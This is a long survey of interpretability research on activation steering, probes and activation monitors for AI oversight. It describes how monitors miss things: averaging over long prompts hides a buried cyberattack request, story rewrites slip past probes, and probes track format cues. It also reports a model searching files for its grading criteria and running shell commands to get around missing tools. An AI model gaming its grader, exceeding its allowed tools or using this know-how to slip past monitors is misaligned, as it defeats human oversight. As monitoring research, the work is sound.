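Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space around activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They took a circle of activations, all the same length, that passed through a natural activation. They ran each point through several layers and measured how far the result moved per degree of rotation, which they call its speed. They call a low-speed area a basin, because the layers bring neighbouring activations closer together there. A peak in speed is a barrier, where the layers push neighbouring activations apart.

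When the circle passed through two natural activations, each usually had its own basin, with a barrier between them. Pairs of synthetic activations, sampled to match the average of natural ones and the correlations between their entries, usually shared a single basin. Barrier height distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model.

Experiments that start from artificial activations have a problem, because these activations can behave differently from real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) replaced the SAE features active in a real activation with others of the same strengths. The resulting activations had less flat plateaus than real ones, even when the new features occurred about as often as the originals and overlapped with one another to a similar degree.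 Feature strengths alone therefore do not determine how much an activation can change before the output does.

Finlayson and colleagues also found basins that correspond to behaviours. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from a response to a harmless question fell into one basin along the refusal direction, while those from a refusal fell into another. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and its later tokens stayed in that basin.

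This suggests that a brief, strong signal can determine the rest of a response. A monitor that averages over all tokens might miss a brief signal for a dangerous action. Later tokens are also hard to interpret, since the refusal direction may be strong there only because the model has already begun to refuse. The researchers show a few example responses from this experiment but don't measure how often it works.

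### Steering into a neighbouring basin

If steering works by moving activations between basins, a push could fail by stopping short of the right basin or by going past it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They steered along the difference between the average activations for the two languages and compared four ways to set the steering strength. For each token, their own method found the nearest basin in the Chinese direction and steered the activation to that basin's point of lowest speed.

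The table gives the share of next tokens that were in Chinese and the share that were clearly in another script, when the model picked its most probable token. The rest, such as punctuation, could belong to either group. The researchers tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia text.

| How the researchers set the strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other | Web text: Chinese | Web text: other |
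|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between averages | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Neighbouring basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen afterwards | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Steering into the neighbouring basin worked slightly better than the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia text, it raised the share of Chinese tokens by one percentage point. On web text, it cut the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6%, which Finlayson and colleagues report in their introduction as a "19% reduction". All the differences are statistically significant, and the larger gain on web text suggests that the method transfers better than a fixed strength tuned on one kind of text.

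The gap to the last row shows that the bottom of the basin is often not the best place to steer to. Part of the gain may also come from not steering when the activation already seems to be in the Chinese basin.

Basins could explain why a response rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Steering would first move activations into a behaviour's basin, making the behaviour more common, and stronger steering would then move them out the other side, making it less common. The language experiment is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because the results don't distinguish steering that was too weak from steering that was too strong. The best strength differs from token to token, so a single threshold on feature strength would be too high for some tokens and too low for others.

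### Asking a model whether researchers have changed its activations

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a reversal, based on experiments testing whether models can notice steering. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. For each of 500 words, such as "bread", they recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They then added four times this difference to the model's activations at layer 37 of 62.

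The model reported an injected thought in 38% of these trials on average, and in none of the trials without an injection. The rate was at least 90% for 55 words, including "garlic" and "trees", and zero for 63, including "silk" and "irony". The researchers classed the 242 words with a rate of at least 32% as successes and the other 258 as failures.

Macar and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that some word vectors point along a direction that makes the model say yes. If so, pushing the activation in the opposite direction should make it say no. They took pairs of words, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and steered with the result in both directions. Both directions made the model report an injected thought in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of success words, but in only 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of failure words.

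For the pairs that worked in both directions, the response curve is low in the middle and high at both ends. In another experiment with the same model, the researchers steered with a series of vectors along the line from the average failure word to the average success word, and the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve. Whether the response saturates or is non-monotonic therefore depends on which direction the researchers vary.

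### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to find out how the later layers produce this two-sided response. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reproduces a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, as a sum of mostly inactive features. They found two groups of features with different response curves.

Evidence carriers become steadily more active as steering gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common just after the layer where the researchers inject the vector. Some respond to particular subjects, such as a feature for geological terms that becomes active when the word is "granite". Others respond to exclamations and informal phrases.

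Gate features are in later layers and promote the answer "No". Macar and colleagues selected the 200 features that most favoured "No" over "Yes". Many of them are most active without steering and weaken as the researchers steer harder in either direction. In ordinary text, the most important gate feature is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO".

The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which explains how features that only rise can produce a response that reverses. In a simplified example, steering with strength x pushes the activation along some axis, and a negative x pushes it the other way. One carrier has strength x when x is positive, another has strength −x when x is negative, and otherwise each is zero. Suppose the gate has strength 10 at rest and loses 2 for every unit of either carrier.

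| Steering strength x | First carrier | Second carrier | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each carrier responds to only one direction, but the gate responds to both. With enough carriers for different directions, a large push along any of them weakens the gate. The gate then no longer supports the default "No", and the model can report that something has changed.

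Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they returned the gates to their unsteered levels with the word vector still in place, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their steered levels without injecting any vector, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore account for much, but not all, of the response. The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect.

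The carriers' effect appears more spread out. Removing all the carriers connected to the main gate roughly doubled the gate's strength for the six words tested. Reducing detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required removing about 441,000 carriers. Giving all the carriers their steered levels in unsteered runs raised detection to only about 10.5%. A monitor therefore couldn't get most of this signal from a small set of carriers.

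### A gate as a signal for a monitor

A gate's strength varies non-monotonically with how far steering has moved the activations. A monitor that raises an alarm when a gate is strong would flag mainly unsteered runs. Raising the alarm when the gate is weak would catch large pushes but would not show their direction, since a gate strength of 4 in the example could mean a push of either −3 or 3. One of the axes on which Gemma detected pushes in both directions runs from casual to formal language, so the same weak gate might accompany opposite changes in the text.

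The gate's relation to the model's answer is simpler, because a weaker gate makes the model more likely to report an injected thought. But the correlation between the main gate's strength and detection was only −0.23. A feature can strongly affect the answer and still predict it poorly by itself, especially when it is one of 200 with similar effects.

The behaviour can also change while the gate's response curve keeps its shape. Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the model and steered at half the usual strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%, but the main gate's response curve was still an upside-down V. This V was much weaker in the pretrained model, which suggests that post-training created most of it.

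The gates resemble the plotted case from Claude Mythos Preview, where steering in either direction made the model search for credentials less often. They show that a trained model can contain features with that shape while its output remains coherent, but not that similar features caused the drop in searches in Claude Mythos Preview, where the model did something different in each direction.

The injected vectors were also unusually strong, each four times as large as the difference made by asking about the word. Macar and colleagues added each vector in a conversation unrelated to its word, and they call the setting "highly artificial". Ordinary text may never suppress the gates this way, because a strong feature for bread normally occurs in text about bread, where it fits the context.

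### Doubts about what the model detects

Steering might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested small models with questions whose correct answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Stronger injections increased the bias towards yes but did not make the models better at detecting the injection. The lack of false reports in Gemma 3 27B does not rule out this bias, because those trials had no injection. The pairs that worked in both directions and the lack of effect from the "Yes" features are better evidence against it.

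Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect injections but ask whether this involves a representation of the model's own state or only sensitivity to something irregular. The answer matters more for claims about introspection than for response curves, because a general detector of irregularities could suppress the gates in the same way.

How a study counts incoherent answers can change the shape of the curve. Macar and colleagues count an incoherent answer as a failure to detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) instead calculates detection rates only among coherent answers, and accepts settings in which as few as 5% of answers are coherent. When strong steering makes most answers incoherent, the detection rate can therefore fall under the first method but rise under the second.

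### Attention heads that control the report

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept vector at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to name the affected token or answer "none", rather than just say yes or no. The researchers read its answer from the probabilities of the first output token, so they did not need a judge model. Across three models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, average accuracy on injected trials was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. Accuracy was below 10% with random vectors of the same size, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the models' success.

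The researchers criticize transcoders because a transcoder is a separate network that only approximates the model. They studied attention heads instead, the units within an attention block that select which tokens to read from. In each model, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which token it named. When the researchers restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the model often answered "none", even though the router heads still carried information about the location. A monitor that read the router heads could therefore detect a clear signal even when that signal would not affect the model's answer.

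Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that no single attention head had much effect and that the feed-forward blocks accounted for most of it. The tasks may explain the difference. Naming a token requires the model to carry information from that token to the end of the prompt, which is what attention does. Zou and colleagues used only one layer and one injection strength for each model, so their experiment can't confirm that a gate's response reverses as steering gets stronger.

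Responses can vary widely at a fixed injection strength. Zou and colleagues injected every concept at the same strength relative to the original activation, then compared concepts that the models located well with a sample that they located poorly. The main change that the injection caused in what the gate heads read was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts. However, the heads were better aligned with that change and read it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The resulting shift in attention towards the right place was 1.8 to 5.3 times as large. A monitor that measured only the relative injection strength would give both groups the same score.

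## Comparisons of how well a direction reads a concept and how well it steers behaviour

In the introspection experiments, some attention heads carried readable information about where an injection had occurred even when the model answered that there had been no injection. Other researchers have measured both reading and steering on the same model, and often found that the direction, layer or feature that reads a concept best has little effect on the model's behaviour.

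### A model that recognizes invented places and describes them anyway

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B. In the first, a single direction both detected the behaviour and controlled it. When users asked for data in the JSON format, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the marks that set off code in a document. The researchers built a direction from the model's output matrix by subtracting the row for a fence from the row for an opening brace. Projections onto this direction separated fenced from unfenced answers, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences. The change was abrupt, with fences in every answer below a strength of 2.5 and in none above 3.5. Adding 100 random directions had no effect.

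The second behaviour was inventing facts. The model answered 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. A difference-of-means direction also separated them perfectly, but steering along it made the model invent answers more often. One SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it up to 50-fold did not change how often the model refused. Steering along a direction built from words that open cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", cut invention from about 70% to 40%.

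A direction built from refusal words such as "cannot" separated real from invented names with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Its cosine similarity to the "Unfortunately" direction was 0.12. Galeone and colleagues found that this angle doesn't predict whether a detection direction will steer. Their two near-perfect detection directions had a similarity of only 0.11 to each other, so there is no single detection direction to measure from. Even for code fences, a difference-of-means direction was almost perpendicular to the direction that removed them.

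The researchers also rotated the "Unfortunately" direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On subtle inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", refusals rose from 13% to 60%. They give no result for the unrotated direction on those questions. In an earlier comparison on 20 invented names, the rotated direction produced 90% refusals and the unrotated one 85%, a difference of one name. The rotation may therefore have contributed little to the increase.

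### Why a probe can rely on directions the model ignores

An accurate probe may have learned something that only correlates with its concept, or something that later layers never use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also points out that a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

Even a linear probe can put most of its weight on noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain this by splitting the activations into uncorrelated directions of variation. The weight that a regression probe gives to each one is

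w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance with the target, s² is the variance of the activations along that direction, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ is zero.

Suppose the target has a variance of 1. Direction A has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the target. Direction B has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01 with the target, which chance alone could produce in a sample of 100. Without a penalty, A gets a weight of 0.05 and B a weight of 1, so the probe points almost entirely along B. With a penalty of λ/n = 1, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.01, so the probe points mostly along A.

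Emneby and colleagues compared how well directions read and steer birth year in Llama 2 7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along a probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's prediction moved to the second person's decade of birth. The unpenalized probe read birth year most accurately, with a squared error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalized probe. But swapping along its direction left the prediction error at 13.7, the same as doing nothing. Swapping along the penalized probe's direction reduced this error to 7.1, and using a direction optimized for the swap reduced it to 6.4.

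The researchers fitted and scored the probes on the same people, which inflates the score of the unpenalised probe. However, they found the same gap in a small transformer, where they used every possible input of up to eight tokens and so had no sampling noise. They chose the size of the penalty by testing interventions, and an even larger penalty made the probe's direction less effective again.

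*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split among SAE features. The features that aligned best with a probe for truth differed from those that mattered most to the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that aligned only with the probe changed mainly the probe's score. Most of this evidence comes from one probe.

### Directions with a large downstream effect

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) calculate how strongly moving the activation along a direction can affect the output. They start from the Jacobian, a table of how fast each token's logit changes with each entry of the activation. Multiplying the Jacobian by a direction v gives the rate at which each logit changes along v. If every logit rises at the same rate, the softmax probabilities stay the same, so only differences between the rates matter. The direction's causal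 capacity is the standard deviation of these rates, with each token weighted by its current probability.

Capacity measures how much the output changes, whether or not the change favours the concept. For a small push, the rate of change in the concept's probability is the product of capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability, so it is near zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation, weighted by token probability, between a token's membership in the concept and the rate at which its logit rises.

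These factors explain the peak in the earlier example, where a model can continue ordinary work, take a bad action or refuse. The logits for these three options rise at rates of 0, 1 and 2.

| Steering strength α | Capacity | Responsiveness of the bad action | Alignment | Rate of change in the bad action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
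| 4 | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.63 | −0.19 |

At the peak, the direction still changes the output strongly, but it removes as much probability from the bad action as it adds. A direction with high capacity can therefore have a non-monotonic response.

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and those directions varied with the context. Across 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept.

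The researchers then trained "causal probes", which are ordinary linear probes confined to the 128 directions to which the model is most sensitive. They chose these directions separately for each concept by averaging the model's sensitivity over the training texts, counting effects on the next eight predictions. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the steering score, which combines the presence of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

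Directions that affect the output therefore contained most of the information the probes needed for detection. However, the causal probes often steered only about as well as a plain difference of means, so their extra computation may bring no improvement over that simplest method. They are also a poor choice for an operator who only wants to read a concept, because they raise the error rate from 6.2% to 9.6%. They could still be worthwhile if they worked better on unfamiliar text, which is a separate question from whether they steer better.

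### Layers that read well but steer badly

The best layer for reading a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, probes trained on audio or images recognized emotion in text best at the last of the 28 layers. When the researchers added a joy vector there with 12% of the activation's length, a separate classifier's probability of joy rose by 0.02, the same as with a random vector of that length.

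Adding the vector at four earlier layers raised the probability by 0.55. The paper describes this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares steering at four layers with steering at only the last. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, though with 30 prompts the confidence interval just included zero. A larger sweep supports the difference, with an increase of 0.19 at layer 18 and almost no effect in the first and last few layers.

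Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best after the emotion's representation has formed but before the output word is fixed. In Qwen, the emotion word typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23, after the best layers for steering. The explanation also roughly fits Phi-4-Multimodal, where the best reading layer was 25 and the best steering layer was 15. It does not fit MiniCPM-o 4.5, where the best reading layer, 10, came before the best steering layer, 19, and steering at four layers had no clear effect.

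Reading accuracy and steering effect had correlations of 0.36 to 0.55 across the layers of each model, so probes are a weak guide to where to steer. A monitor can work well at a layer that is useless for steering. But a response curve from steering at layer 18 doesn't describe a monitor at layer 27, because the same amount of steering has a different effect there.

### Probe accuracy and the effect of removing a direction

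In Yap's sweeps, probe accuracy did not predict the pattern of the response. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) propose that accuracy matters once it is high enough. They asked models trivia questions and followed correct answers with a user objection, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Sometimes the model flipped, meaning it changed its correct answer to a wrong one. To find a direction for flipping, they compared activations just before flips with activations just before the model kept its correct answer to the same question.

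They then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer. Removal tests whether the naturally occurring amount of the feature affects the behaviour, which strong amplification does not test.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in flip rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
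| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

All three directions predicted flips better than directions from shuffled labels did, but only the best predictor had a detectable effect when removed. Removing it cut the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, which leaves almost three-quarters of the flips. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's accuracy, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether it has a causal role.

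One positive result among three models can't establish that rule. The interval for the smallest model includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction might have the same effect as the best one. Llama's interval excludes such a drop, but Llama differs from Qwen in much more than the accuracy of this direction. The flips and holds in each comparison also followed different kinds of objection, so the AUROC may partly reflect the objection's wording. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers postponed that test because of its cost.

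### SAE features for concepts and for functions

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether features with clear labels are a good choice for both reading and steering. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict which texts would activate it. They scored steering by how well amplifying a feature brought its concept into the output while the model stayed fluent and followed instructions.

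The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. In a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved by 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how well an individual feature's label predicts its effect.

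In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined individual features with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They collected many contexts in which a feature was active, set the feature to zero in each, and recorded how every logit changed. Removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line, so any difference between contexts in the direction of the logit changes comes from the later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, few features had a consistent effect across contexts.

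How a feature's effects varied between contexts depended on what the feature did. Concept features carry stable information, such as which country a city is in. Their effects varied but often stayed within a few directions. Function features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying the word that followed it. Their effects were mostly scattered, as we would expect if the word to copy is different each time.

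Function features can still strongly affect the output. In one SAE, removing nine of them cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing other features of similar strength and frequency left it at 93.6% on average. A feature for copying might be equally active when an agent copies a recipe and when it copies a stolen password, so a monitor on that feature would detect the copying but couldn't distinguish the two cases.

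An SAE feature may also be better for steering than for reading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn the right direction for reconstructing activations while its separate detection weights almost never make the feature fire, because other features outcompete it. Steering along that direction could then work, while a monitor that relied on the feature's activation would miss the concept at any threshold.

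Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether easily computed statistics could predict, before any steering, whether steering a feature would have a consistent effect across contexts and how much it would disturb other features. Duan measured both properties for 300 features in each of four models. The statistics, which included how close a feature's direction was to those of other features and how often it was active together with them, predicted these properties better than the feature's frequency or strength alone did, although only weakly in Gemma 2 2B.

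The most useful statistic differed between models. The new features Duan chose using the predictions were more consistent and less disruptive in GPT-2 small, but only more consistent in Pythia 70M and only less disruptive in Llama 3.1 8B. Duan steered at a single strength, so the method predicts side effects at that strength but not whether a response levels off or reverses as the strength increases.

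### When a monitor needs only prediction

A monitor can use a direction that has no effect on behaviour, just as a barometer predicts storms even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. The Neyman–Pearson rule depends only on how often each score occurs among bad and harmless transcripts, so a non-causal direction is good enough as long as those frequencies stay the same. This is most likely when the operator tests the monitor on the same model, kinds of task and formats that it will be used on.

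A probe can stop tracking a concept when the format of the prompts changes. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish test questions from ordinary use. As is usual, the test questions came from benchmarks and the ordinary prompts from user chats, so the two groups also differed in format. Devbunova then tested the probe on two groups with the formats reversed, and trained a second probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

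| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without the benchmark structure had almost no effect, so the first probe was responding to structure. When the formats were reversed, it was wrong on nearly every prompt, despite its near-perfect score on the original groups.

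The experiment provides weaker evidence about what the model believes. A model could reasonably take a multiple-choice question for a test, whoever wrote it, and an opening line from a dialogue benchmark may contain no sign that it is part of a test. The second probe's perfect score on those lines may also mean that it learned to recognize the dataset. Mixing formats in training removes format as a shortcut but can leave others.

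*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with labels for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation). Each label came from a different dataset. A probe on Qwen3 14B reached 100% accuracy, but steering along the differences between the groups worked no better than steering in random directions. Five of 20 random directions did at least as well.

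The paper's main evidence is that accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed information about format from the activations. This proves little, because the information they removed included the source dataset, which matched the reasoning label exactly, so removing it would also have erased a genuine difference in reasoning.

A direction can also fail on new text when it is used to predict the model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well probes predicted whether a model would write a particular marker. One direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark but below 0.5 on WildChat, a collection of user conversations. A high threshold on WildChat would therefore tend to select the wrong transcripts.

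Choosing a direction with a causal effect gives some protection against reading a correlate instead of the concept, since later layers don't respond to everything that accompanies the concept in the training data. But a direction's effect varies with context, and a direction that steers well may still read the concept poorly, as the refusal direction did for invented names.

A probe can also fail to predict behaviour even when it reads its concept perfectly. Gemma 2 2B invented answers to about 70% of the questions about things that don't exist, so a perfect detector of invented names would catch all of those answers, and about 70% of its alarms would be correct. Llama 3.2 1B refused all such questions, so an equally accurate detector in that model would raise only false alarms.

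Further training can reverse the scores. Galeone and colleagues projected activations from two versions of Gemma 2 2B onto the "Unfortunately" direction. In the instruction-trained version, invented names scored 49.8 higher than real ones on average. In the base version they scored 23.2 lower, although the output matrix that defines the direction is nearly the same in both versions. An operator who reused one version's threshold on the other would flag mostly the wrong group.

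## Evidence from activation monitors in use and under test

Activation monitors have missed a great deal in tests, including 99% of one kind of attack. Where the cause is clear, it is a weak signal, averaging over too much text, or a badly placed threshold. None of the tests below shows a monitor missing bad behaviour because the behaviour becomes rarer at high feature strength. Most could not have shown this, because they report how much a monitor caught at one or two thresholds, not how common the behaviour was at each score.

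### Monitors that AI companies run

To monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training, Anthropic's researchers started with a list of concepts, including deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find SAE features for each concept. The researchers added features that had stood out in individual transcripts. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and applied the 99th-percentile flag to each feature's maximum. The Claude-based pipeline then removed the uninteresting groups of flagged transcripts and filtered the rest for concerning behaviour, and the researchers reviewed the most concerning groups by hand.

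Anthropic describes three of the many episodes found this way. In one, the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored and found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired during the search. In another, the model lacked the tools to finish a browser task, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran shell commands from there, while features for snooping and for bypassing security were active. In the third, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it was considering this.

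In these episodes, strong features led reviewers to behaviour worth knowing about, and Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems this revealed. But Anthropic reports neither the pipeline's miss rate nor the rate of bad behaviour at each feature strength. If some behaviour was most common at moderate strengths, reviewers could not have found that out from the flagged transcripts alone.

The number of flags is also harder to interpret than "99th percentile" suggests. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the comparison set, so 20 independent features would together flag about 18%. Longer transcripts tend to have higher maximums. If one harmless token in 100,000 passed the threshold by chance, the monitor would flag 1% of harmless transcripts with 1,000 tokens and 39% of those with 50,000. Anthropic does not describe an adjustment for length.

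Anthropic has since moved towards monitors that do not depend on the strength of a single feature. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that translate activations into text are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the motivation is that newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only its text may catch less.

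*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how one of these translators learns. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. It doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training. A monitor that reads these descriptions could in principle distinguish a model about to refuse a dangerous task from one about to carry it out, even if a danger feature is equally strong in both.

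OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. If the later layers examine only what the probes flag, they can't catch anything the probes miss. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

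### Attacks hidden in long prompts

Google has published more detailed error rates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini products. They trained most of the tested probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, chose each threshold on one set of data and measured errors on another. When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

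| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
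| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the request | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The long prompts placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. The corresponding harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Averaging scores over that many tokens dilutes almost any signal. For example, if a 500-token request scores 10 on every token and 900,000 other tokens score zero, the average is about 0.006.

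The linear probe in the second row learned its direction in the same way as the first, but it scored each prompt by the highest moving average of the tokens' scores instead of the average over the whole prompt. It caught nearly all the long attacks, so the direction did respond to them, and averaging over the whole prompt had diluted that response. However, it also raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

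The selected probe was a compromise that passes each activation through a small neural network, calculates a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

The 99% miss rate shows that a transcript's feature strength depends on the method chosen to combine the strengths of its tokens. The same feature could have a rising response curve when the score is the maximum token strength and a flat one when it is the average. The miss rate is unrelated to the problem of a behaviour that peaks and then declines.

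Kramár and colleagues also labelled the requests, not Gemini's responses. Gemini might refuse many of the requests the probes flag, or comply with many they miss. The error rates therefore measure how well the probes detect attempted misuse, not how often they miss harmful responses.

### What a certified threshold guarantees

Operators often choose a threshold from a sample of harmless transcripts. Gao explains how large that sample must be to support a claim about the false positive rate. Suppose an operator wants a rate of at most 5% and sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks. The true rate exceeds 5% only if every one of those scores was below the 95th percentile of all harmless tasks, which happens with probability 0.95^m. That probability is 5.1% for 58 tasks and 4.8% for 59, so the operator needs at least 59 tasks for 95% confidence.

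A limit of 10% requires 29 harmless tasks, and a limit of 1% requires 299. With more tasks, the operator can choose a lower threshold, such as the second-highest score, and still certify the same limit.

The calculation uses no bad transcripts. A monitor that gave every task a random number could pass it with 59 harmless tasks, but would flag bad tasks no more often than harmless ones. A certificate for false alarms therefore doesn't show whether the monitor catches anything. It also can't reveal a peak in the response curve, because it has no information about how the bad transcripts score.

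The 59 tasks must be independent, so ten attempts at one task do not count as ten tasks. In a test on an agent that used business software through a browser, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent kinds of harmless task for calibration. That was too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms, which is the only reason its false positive rate was zero.

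A certificate also depends on new harmless tasks resembling the calibration tasks. In the test on hijacked agents, Gao used 100 harmless cases to certify a false-alarm limit of 10%. One probe then flagged 18.7% of the harmless test cases. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so the calibration and test cases probably differed.

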